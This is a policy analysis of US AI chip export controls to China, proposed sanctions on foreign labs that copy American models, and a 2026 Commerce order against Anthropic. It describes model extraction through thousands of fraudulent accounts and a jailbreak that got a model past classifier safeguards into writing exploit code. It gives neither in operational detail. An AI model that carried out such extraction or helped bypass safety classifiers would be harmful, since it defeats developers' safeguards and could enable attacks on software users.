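The United States approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Few of the chips seem to have reached them. In November 2026 Reuters found that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* carries the Reuters report and adds that several large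 Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in recent months. Smaller numbers had arrived through intermediaries.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the three months to 25 October. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that on 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China", but did not say why.

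Nvidia stopped shipping H200 chips to China even though the American government had not withdrawn its permission. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused deliveries even before then, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia was also under heavy political pressure at home. A more ordinary explanation is that the chip was two generations old. Kress told CNBC that Nvidia no longer shipped H200s to any country, according to Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*.

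Counting American licences would therefore overstate how much the controls had loosened in practice. Chinese companies received tens of thousands of H200s through approved imports, against a ceiling of almost 900,000. But the chips in Hong Kong amount to two-thirds of that ceiling, and they could cross the border quickly if Beijing allowed it.

Prices suggest that Chinese companies wanted far more chips than they got. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times the price a year earlier, CNA reports. American and Chinese restrictions and rapid growth in demand all contributed to the shortage, so the price cannot show how much effect the American controls still had.

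### The affiliates rule

The *Entity List* is the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which controlled exports need a licence. Until 2025 a listed company could often buy through a subsidiary that was not on the list. On 29 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least half. For example, a company is covered if one listed party owns 30 per cent and another owns 20 per cent (The National Law Review, *BIS's 50% Rule*, 2026).

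On 9 October China announced export controls on rare earths, metals used in electronics, cars and weapons. Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) reports that the commerce ministry presented them partly as a response to the affiliates rule. The controls included their own 50 per cent ownership test. On 30 October the two governments agreed a trade truce under which each would suspend its new restrictions. The American rule had applied for about six weeks when the bureau formally suspended it for a year.

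The suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end on 9 November 2026. In September the two governments extended the truce by two months, and the bureau then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) stresses that the bureau has not repealed the rule and can reinstate it without further notice. The rule was still suspended in early December 2026.

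This suspension was a better deal than a waiver granted for a vague promise, because Washington received a specific concession and can restore the rule if China restores its controls. But China had imposed those controls only three weeks before the truce. Other targets could reasonably conclude that they can escape an American restriction by withholding something American manufacturers cannot do without. Iran's disruption of oil shipping had a similar effect in March 2026.

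### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in another country. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules. In October 2023 it banned exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether the ban covered such rentals.

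In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. For the next eighteen months, companies had reason to think that renting these chips was allowed.

On 16 November 2026 the bureau released a rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. The total is the sum of the chips' ratings. An H200 rates about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 of them, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). For Nvidia's newer chips, VOA's *US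 moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the figure at about 330. The threshold is low, since several Chinese internet companies had each imported more than ten times as much computing power in licensed H200s.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting the work between sites. If a data centre will not say who its customers are, the rule presumes that the supplier knows it needs a licence. The bureau also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. Another exception covers systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

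Above the threshold, the bureau will decide applications case by case rather than impose a ban. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) takes this to mean that the bureau is open to granting them. The rule does not specify what the bureau will consider. If the bureau approves most applications, Chinese companies will keep much of their access, and the rule will mainly produce information about who is renting what.

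Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face "future export restrictions". This part of the rule does threaten a conditional sanction. A Malaysian operator that keeps a large Chinese customer without a licence may lose its supply of American chips, much as a foreign bank could lose its American accounts for handling Iranian oil payments. The threat could be effective, because a data centre that rents out Nvidia chips has a great deal to lose.

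Operators also have some reason to doubt it. The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered some rentals, including those in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has invited companies that broke the rule to report themselves. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously asked Congress for a law on remote access, which suggests it was unsure of its authority. The House passed such a bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. An operator could reasonably wait to see whether a court rejects the bureau's interpretation, or apply for a licence in the hope of getting one.

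### Does selling chips give Washington leverage?

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips was better than pushing China to build its own. On this view, strict controls had handed the Chinese market to the domestic chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon. Selling China slightly older chips would win customers back and leave Washington with something to withhold later. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

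Imports would slow Huawei only if they replaced Chinese chips instead of adding to them. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, calls China's inability to make advanced chips in quantity the "central bottleneck" holding it back. If Chinese factories can already sell every chip they produce, H200s take no business from them in the short run and only give China more computing power. The administration's argument is stronger in the long run, because a chipmaker that expects Nvidia to take its future customers may invest less. But China's chip industry also depends on state support, which a government worried about relying on American supply is unlikely to cut.

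The leverage is also weaker than it looks because chips last. A recipient of American aid loses it as soon as the United States stops giving it, but a chip buyer keeps every chip it already has and loses only replacements and growth. If a company runs 100,000 American chips and plans to buy 20,000 more each year, a ban would leave it with a sixth less computing power than planned after one year. The shortfall would grow after that, so the threat takes years to reach full strength. Renting out chips would give Washington faster leverage, since a data centre can cut off a customer overnight. If leverage were the main aim, officials should have preferred renting to selling, but in November 2026 they restricted renting and left the H200 licensing policy in place.

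Critics of the January rule focused on its safeguards. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS found "significant verification challenges", because a buyer can transfer chips to another user once the chips are in China. The laboratory test measures only a chip's speed, so the bureau depends largely on what the Chinese buyer tells the exporter about who will use it. The most likely buyers also have documented links to the Chinese military, and the Defense Department has named Tencent a "Chinese Military Company". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, replied that Nvidia "must live with" detailed licensing terms. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations concluded that no policy could be permissive, enforceable and safe at once, and that the United States should sell China no AI chips.

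Better tracking would help with some of this. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install software that can report the chips' location, according to the journalist Maggie Eastland. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to add a tracking requirement to the annual defence bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would restrict sales of the best chips. Tracking can show that a chip has left the building it was sold to, but not that an approved customer is using it to train a model for the army.

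The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025, and American officials have said that the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot trained models on banned Blackwell chips. Advocates of sales can argue that such a leaky ban gives up revenue for little benefit. But the high prices of smuggled chips show that smuggling falls far short of demand, and a legal trade would make it easier for buyers to pass off smuggled chips as legal purchases.

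### How Beijing responded

Under Biden, China lobbied hard for better chips. When Trump began to offer them, it became a reluctant buyer.

| American decision | Chinese response |
|---|---|
| H20 sales allowed again, July 2025 | Officials question Tencent and ByteDance about their purchases, tell leading companies to stop buying, and tighten customs checks |
| Affiliates rule, September 2025 | New controls on rare earths, which China suspends when Washington suspends its rule |
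| H200 sales allowed, December 2025 | Officials tell companies to pause orders, then admit limited numbers |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | The commerce ministry threatens countermeasures but does not name any |

After Beijing told companies to stop buying H20s, about 700,000 of the chips Nvidia had promised to Chinese customers were left idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. Beijing officially cited security, but Khawam thinks it more likely wanted to protect its own chipmakers and press for something better than the H20.

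The second motive would imply that American bans had lost credibility, since a government holds out for a better offer only if it thinks one may come. A better offer did come, five months after the H20 ban ended. McGuire called China's later refusal of the H200 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", and AJ Kourabi of the research firm SemiAnalysis thought China wanted both self-sufficiency and the best chip available in the meantime. Trump has since given Beijing another reason to wait by suggesting, during his visit to Asia in November 2026, that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

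Trump might have allowed H200 sales even if China had bought every H20 on offer. Nvidia had lobbied for months to sell the H200, and Trump made his decision after trade talks with Xi Jinping. Refusing the H200 has not yet won China anything better, and almost a year later it still faced the ban on Blackwell, along with a new restriction on renting.

Beijing's rationing of the H200 looks more like industrial policy than bargaining. In July 2026 Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training models, where Chinese chips are weakest. Officials wanted them to use Chinese processors for running finished models, which is easier. They also reportedly made companies buy domestic chips alongside the imports. A government that only wanted to bargain would have little reason to set these conditions. Wei Shaojun, a leader of China's semiconductor association,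 told state media that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better".

Washington's reversals strengthened that policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese company gains 40 by using American chips while it can get them, but loses 60 if a new ban forces it to switch. American chips are worth choosing only if the chance of a ban is below 40 per cent. A government that imposes a ban and withdraws it within months may persuade buyers that neither its bans nor its permissions will last. Doubt about the permissions undermines Sacks's plan, which needed Chinese customers to feel safe enough to depend on American supply.

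Chinese companies do not seem to have worried much about another ban. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia processor that the export rules allow, Reuters reported in October 2026, and buyers paid three times the previous year's price for H200 servers. Their government was holding them back. It may have taken the risk more seriously than they did, since it has to consider the whole country's supply. But if China had refused the chips mainly because it feared American unreliability, the companies whose data centres would suffer would probably have shown some caution too. Industrial aims better explain most of what Beijing did with the H20 and H200. The affiliates rule is stronger evidence of lost credibility, because China retaliated against a specific restriction and had it lifted within weeks.

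By late 2026 Chinese officials also seemed to be assessing which Americans made the decisions. The Bureau of Industry and Security made the unusual admission that it had written the remote-access rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Rush Doshi, who advised Biden on China, attributed the rule to a scandal around Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the leading advocate of sales to China. Huang had resigned days earlier after admitting to an affair with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denied. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. A Chinese scholar quoted in *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, an article in the state outlet Global Times, blamed the rule on domestic pressure and rivalry between departments.

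The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry complained that it broke understandings between the two leaders, but Xi received Trump warmly. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that "Trump is Xi's best option" for preventing further controls. If Beijing sees it that way, it can infer little from Trump's leniency about what a different president would do. Trump may also have less to offer since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November.

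## Proposed sanctions on foreign labs that copy American AI models

Members of Congress introduced two bills in 2026 that would penalise foreign AI developers for copying American models without permission. Unlike the chip controls, the bills would punish a particular act, which makes them the closest AI counterpart to the nonproliferation laws.

### The accusations

Most leading American models are *closed*. Customers can send them questions over the internet, but the developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, on its own servers. Someone who collects enough of the answers can still use them to train another model, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. *Model extraction*, or adversarial distillation, is distilling another company's closed model without its permission.

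In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI warned lawmakers that DeepSeek was also targeting its models, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek* (2026). In an April memorandum, the White House made a similar charge against foreign developers, mainly in China, and the Chinese government denied it.

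In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.AI), according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract protected reasoning from its models. It linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and attributes that performance to architectural changes.

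Anthropic's September total was about twelve times its February total, and Anthropic accused Moonshot both times. The totals don't prove that copying increased, because they may cover different periods and Anthropic may have become better at detecting it. But they give no sign that the public accusations, or the bills that followed, deterred the labs from continuing.

### Two bills, clause by clause

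U.S. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) on 15 April. Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (S. 5252), or BLADE Act, on 5 August. Kim's office says the BLADE Act is meant to deter foreign actors from stealing the capabilities of American AI companies (*Senators Kim and Hagerty Lead Colleagues in Introducing Bill*, 2026).

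Both bills define the forbidden act in nearly the same words. A foreign person or company commits it by extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation, in order to build or improve another model, and by getting around access controls, using fraudulent credentials, or breaking terms of service that prohibit this use. Officials can infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume and timing of the activity or the coordinated use of many accounts. They do not have to show that the lab's government knew, the proof Warren Christopher said he lacked when he declined to punish China over the ring magnets in 1996.

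The bills also cover foreign companies that knowingly sell access to accounts that evade a model owner's location limits. Neither bill is limited to China, so a lab in an allied country could trigger the penalties.

| Step | House bill, as introduced | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Determination | The State Department assesses who has copied American models, within 180 days | The Commerce Department does so, within 180 days |
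| Entity List | Within 210 days, a committee of officials votes on whether to add labs identified after the first assessment | Within 210 days, officials "shall" add every lab identified |
| Subsidiaries | The vote also covers affiliates, with a 50 per cent ownership test | Officials must also list subsidiaries in which the lab owns at least 50 per cent |
| Blocking sanctions, which freeze property and ban transactions | The president "may" impose them | The president "shall" impose them |
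| Waiver | None | The president can waive either penalty for a particular lab after sending Congress a certification of national interest and a report explaining it |

The House bill has no waiver because it hardly needs one. The president can spare a lab by not using the power to block its property. By the earlier arithmetic, if officials identify a lab 60 per cent of the time and the president then blocks its property half the time, a sanction worth 100 has an expected penalty of 30. The expected penalty is the same for a mandatory sanction that the president waives half the time.

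Under the House bill, the president can be lenient by doing nothing, and Congress may never learn that he considered the case. The BLADE Act requires him to sign a certification and explain it to Congress first, although part of the explanation can be classified. That requirement should make leniency somewhat rarer and would certainly make it easier to see. A researcher who counted waivers would find some under the BLADE Act and none under the House bill, and could wrongly conclude that the House bill was stricter.

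The House bill gives officials little new power. A committee from several departments already decides who goes on the Entity List, and the president can freeze foreign property after declaring a national emergency. The bill mainly adds a required assessment, a public list of offenders and a deadline for the vote.

### Past copying

The BLADE Act requires both Entity List restrictions and an asset freeze for labs that have already copied American models, and its text offers no way to earn relief by stopping. A lab drops off the bill's public list of "attackers" if officials find no attack in the past year, but the bill does not say that either penalty ends with the listing. The House bill partly avoids this weakness.

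A lab that copied a model in 2025 would therefore have less reason to stop copying in 2027. Suppose the sanction would cost it 100, and it faces a 48 per cent chance of being punished for its past copying even if it stops, against 60 per cent if it continues. Stopping reduces its expected penalty by only 12, so it would continue if further copying were worth 30. A lab that has never copied a model would avoid the full expected penalty of 60 by not starting, so the bill would deter newcomers better than the labs that prompted it.

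The House bill's committee vote applies only to labs that officials identify in reviews of new attacks after the first assessment. This gives a lab a chance to avoid the Entity List by stopping its attacks. It comes close to an amnesty, but it provides the assurance that the Senate version lacks. The president could still freeze the lab's property for earlier attacks.

A waiver could supply the assurance that the BLADE Act lacks. The president could offer one to a lab that deleted what it had copied and accepted checks on its future training, much as the 2010 Iran law spared companies that pledged to leave Iran. But the bill does not require him to set these conditions, and he could waive the penalty for a lab that was still copying if he certified that the waiver served the national interest.

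### Where a penalty could stall

If the BLADE Act became law on 31 December 2026, its timetable would look like this.

| Deadline | What officials must do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 29 June 2027 | Finish the assessment | Commerce could finish late, or decide that the evidence against a lab is too weak |
| 29 July 2027 | Report to Congress and add labs to the Entity List | Commerce could name individuals and leave out their employer, or the president could waive the listing |
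| None | Freeze the labs' property | The president could delay indefinitely, or waive the penalty |
| Within a year of the first report, then yearly for three years | Name further offenders | The bill sets no separate deadline for penalising labs named later |

Congress has set similar deadlines before, and the State Department repeatedly missed those for reporting on weapons transfers to Iran, North Korea and Syria.

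Being able to name individuals matters because OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot. The duty to add names to the Entity List covers only "entities", so a finding that a few employees had acted alone would leave Moonshot off the list.

The House bill requires a committee vote by day 210, but that vote covers only labs identified after the first assessment, which can take until day 180. If officials take the full 180 days, a lab would have to copy a model, get caught and come before the committee within 30 days to be covered by that vote. The bill sets no date for any later vote.

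Even if officials met every deadline, a lab could copy an American model, release its own and start on the next one in the seven months before the first penalty. Moonshot released major models about six months apart, in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026.

### Progress in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records that the committee approved H.R. 8283 on 22 April by 43 votes to none. The committee also adopted Huizenga's *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (2026), which moved the first assessment and the public list from the State Department to Commerce. In 2025, a senior State Department official had publicly accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military, while Commerce was holding back additions to the Entity List. The amendment therefore gave the determination to the department that had been slower to act, though this may also have been simpler,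 since Commerce runs the Entity List.

In June Huizenga offered the bill's text as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), the House version of the annual defence bill. The amendment kept the committee vote and the word "may". The BLADE Act went to the Senate Banking Committee, whose chairman, Tim Scott, is one of its sponsors.

In November lawmakers circulated parts of the BLADE Act as possible additions to the final defence bill, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that Scott and the other congressional leaders then agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. The BLADE Act is not among them, but its provisions could still appear in the final text, which negotiators had not released by early December. If neither bill passes before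 this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one.

### The Entity List stops growing

As of early December 2026, there were no reports that the government had put any lab on the Entity List for copying an American model. It had listed Chinese AI developers for other reasons. It added Zhipu in January 2025 for allegedly helping the Chinese military. It added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence that March because officials concluded that the academy had developed large models for military purposes, which the academy denied, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*.

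The Straits Times reported in June 2026 that the interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the list in 2025, but that Commerce had not published the additions. Officials had accused DeepSeek of helping the military and of using shell companies to get American chips. Anthropic's accusation came later, so the failure to list DeepSeek was not a decision to forgive copying. It does show that a committee vote, the main step the House bill would require, may not lead to a listing.

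People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. The bureau did not directly answer questions about the delay, but said it used the list and other tools every day. By June the bureau had gone longer without adding to the list than at any time in over a decade, according to Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

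The pause began around the trade truce of October 2025, which fits the sources' explanation, though none of them tied the restraint to a particular summit. On 23 November 2026, four days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Commerce added seven Southeast Asian companies, including Singapore's Megaspeed, which had been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce may have waited until the meeting was over, but a simpler explanation is political pressure. Megaspeed had been at the centre of the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive for almost a month, and members of Congress were demanding to know why Commerce had not punished it sooner.

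DeepSeek could in theory treat its unpublished listing as a warning, since Commerce could publish it at any time. But a warning works best if the target knows how to avoid the penalty. There is no public statement of what would keep DeepSeek off the list, and the company has reason to think the decision depends more on relations between Washington and Beijing than on anything it does.

### Two earlier company penalties

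A Chinese lab deciding how seriously to take these threats would also look at what happened to the telecoms equipment makers ZTE and Huawei.

ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American technology to Iran. In April 2018 Commerce found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible, and banned American companies from supplying it for seven years. ZTE relied heavily on American chips and software, and within weeks it announced that its main operations had stopped. In May Trump wrote on Twitter that he and Xi were working to get the company back into business. ZTE agreed in June to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept an American-chosen compliance team for ten years. Commerce lifted the ban in July. The Senate voted to restore the ban, but Congress dropped the provision from that year's defence bill.

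A lab could learn from this that Commerce can nearly close a company that depends on American supplies, and that a Chinese leader can get the American president to intervene. But ZTE had to give up far more for its relief than China did for its missile waivers in the 1990s, so another company is unlikely to have wanted to go through the same thing.

Huawei's case shows why counting waivers can mislead. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in May 2019, after prosecutors charged it with evading the Iran sanctions and stealing trade secrets. Within days Commerce issued a 90-day licence that let American companies continue some dealings with Huawei, and it extended the licence five times before letting it expire in August 2020. Anyone judging by the extensions alone would have wrongly expected the penalty to lapse.

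American policy toward Huawei became much harsher despite the extensions of its temporary licence. The licence mainly protected existing customers, such as rural American telephone companies that used Huawei equipment, so the extensions gave little indication of how Washington would treat Huawei's new products. The Commerce Department also approved many sales of less advanced technology, but in 2020 it cut Huawei off from foreign-made chips produced with American tools. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 29 per cent in 2021.

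Huawei responded by developing more of its own technology, including the Ascend processors that Chinese labs now use for AI. Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on systems built around Ascend processors, according to VOA. American sanctions on Huawei have thus helped create a supplier for the next Chinese company that loses access to American chips. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

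### Proving who copied

Seismometers around the world record nuclear tests, whereas model extraction looks like a customer asking a lot of questions. The model's owner can see which accounts sent the questions, but resellers and false identities can hide who received the answers.

A finished model is not conclusive evidence either. Text from American models is all over the internet, so a model can pick up their phrasing even if its developer never queried them. Officials would have a stronger case if they could connect a network of accounts to a lab's staff and show that the questions sent from those accounts matched abilities the lab was training at the time. Both bills list this kind of timing as relevant evidence.

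Anthropic, OpenAI and other American developers hold most of the evidence, and they compete with the labs they accuse. Their expertise makes them useful witnesses, but a Chinese lab can plausibly say that they are trying to damage a rival. Under both bills, developers would share evidence with the government voluntarily, and officials could not publish their confidential information without permission. A developer might refuse permission because the details would help others avoid detection. The public could then see a lab's name on the list without seeing the proof, which would make it harder for Washington to persuade other governments to join the sanctions.

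Doubtful evidence also gives officials an honest reason to do nothing, or an excuse to wait, as they did over Pakistan's smuggling in 1987 and China's M-11 missiles in the 1990s. The BLADE Act lowers the proof needed by allowing officials to infer a purpose, but a reluctant official can still doubt who was behind an account.

### How much a lab would lose

The Entity List would hurt some labs less than others. Zhipu has been on it for almost two years and has continued to develop large models. Anthropic accused it of copying Claude while it was listed. Listing Zhipu again for copying models would add little, so only blocking sanctions would be a new threat to it.

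Moonshot has more to lose because it rents computing power to train its models and prefers providers outside China. People familiar with its operations told Reuters that the usual six months between its major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. But Commerce's remote-access rule of November 2026 already puts that supply at risk whether or not Moonshot copies anything, and a lab that expects to lose its supply anyway has little reason to avoid copying in order to keep it.

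Alibaba has the most to lose from blocking sanctions because its shares trade in New York, it has a large international business and many of its investors are American. Sanctions would also hurt those investors, so a president would find it harder to sanction Alibaba than a small start-up. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce had approved 75,000 American chips for Alibaba by May 2026. Anthropic named Alibaba four months later.

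Many Chinese labs publish their models' weights, which further weakens the penalty. Anyone can download such a model and run it without dealing with the lab again. If a lab puts copied abilities into a published model, a later asset freeze cannot remove them from the thousands of other computers that have it. Similarly, sanctions imposed after a nuclear test can punish the country but cannot undo the test.

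American companies that use these models would also have to work out how a ban on transactions affected them. The emergency powers law behind both bills exempts "informational materials" from the president's authority, and lawyers could argue that freely published weights qualify. If officials rejected that argument, the companies might lobby for a waiver, as satellite makers did in the 1990s. A lab that sells access to its models would lose more than one that gives them away, because American customers and banks could no longer pay it.

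### What the labs can infer

As of late 2026, foreign labs have seen several public accusations of copying but no American sanctions for it. They have also seen Commerce withhold more than 100 listings that a committee had approved. In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office predicts that the House bill would affect "very few additional people and entities". The bill's likely targets can read that prediction, and it may have added to their confidence. However, it is a budget estimate rather than a forecast of deterrence, and only a few foreign labs may be copying on a large scale.

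The BLADE Act would change this calculation more than the House bill would, because it would require officials to name offenders publicly and the president to explain any leniency. If the first assessment arrived on time and sanctions followed, a lab that had expected to escape them would quickly have to reconsider. A waiver for a lab that continued copying would have the opposite effect, especially if it came just before a summit and imposed no conditions. One such waiver would not prove that the next lab was safe from sanctions, because Huawei's experience shows that Washington can grant small favours while tightening the main penalty.

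The American companies have also reduced the benefits of copying by blocking it themselves. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that their safeguards had helped delay GLM-5.5, Zhipu's next flagship model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that these efforts would have the quicker effect, since labs use other models' answers mainly to refine a model after its basic training. He expected limits on computing power to do more damage to the large training runs that produce new flagship models.

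Better safeguards also make a sanction more effective by reducing the gain from copying. In the original example, copying was worth 30 and deterrence failed when the president waived half of all penalties. If safeguards reduce the gain to 20, deterrence holds until he waives two-thirds. Companies can improve their safeguards without waiting for a determination, and a president who wants to please Beijing cannot waive those safeguards.

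## Penalties tied to AI development itself: the June 2026 export order and treaty proposals

The bills against model copying would punish a foreign lab for taking an ability from an American company, but not for developing the same ability itself, however dangerous it was. No American sanctions law yet penalises a country or company for building a dangerous AI system. The nearest example is an order the Commerce Department gave Anthropic, an American company, in June 2026.

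### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Developers call a way around such safeguards a *jailbreak*.

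Researchers at Amazon found one. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. He ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

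Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter. In July Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026), though he would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He also said that the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review licence applications, did not have to approve a letter of this kind.

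### A doubtful legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security notes that officials have used these letters to restrict sales to specific buyers who might be involved with weapons of mass destruction. According to Mondaq, the government also used one to stop Nvidia's H20 sales to China in 2025.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The regulation was an odd basis for an order covering all foreigners.

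It was also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau had advised companies that letting foreign customers use software over the internet was not an export, as long as the company did not hand over the underlying technology. Fable 5 is a closed model, so its users do not receive the weights. Commerce could reply that a foreign lab can still extract the model's abilities from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the export rules cover a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program does not count as an export, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from it to the source code.

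On 23 June one of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later. A lab that expected to win in court would have less reason to fear the next such order, but it could still lose weeks of sales before a judge ruled.

### What Anthropic did to regain access

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. On 30 June he told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to customers the next day, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

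By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government early access to future models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a common industry safety standard.

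Anthropic maintained that the danger had been small because every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. It also reported that the Commerce Department's AI testers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. If it was right, the government had imposed a worldwide restriction over a minor flaw and then lifted it in exchange for some broad promises. China had also won relief from missile sanctions with promises, but Anthropic had a working fix in place before its customers got Fable 5 back.

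### How far the order resembles a sanction

The order was an export control on a domestic company. Nobody had announced in advance that a developer would lose its foreign customers if someone jailbroke its model, and no official had to determine that Anthropic had broken a rule. The order also did not restrict development, so Anthropic could keep training new models. It could also have kept serving Americans if it had been able to tell which users were American.

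For other developers, though, it quickly became a threat. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that asked developers to show the government their most advanced models before release but expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and the company waited until July for approval to release the model widely. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the process is therefore voluntary in name only.

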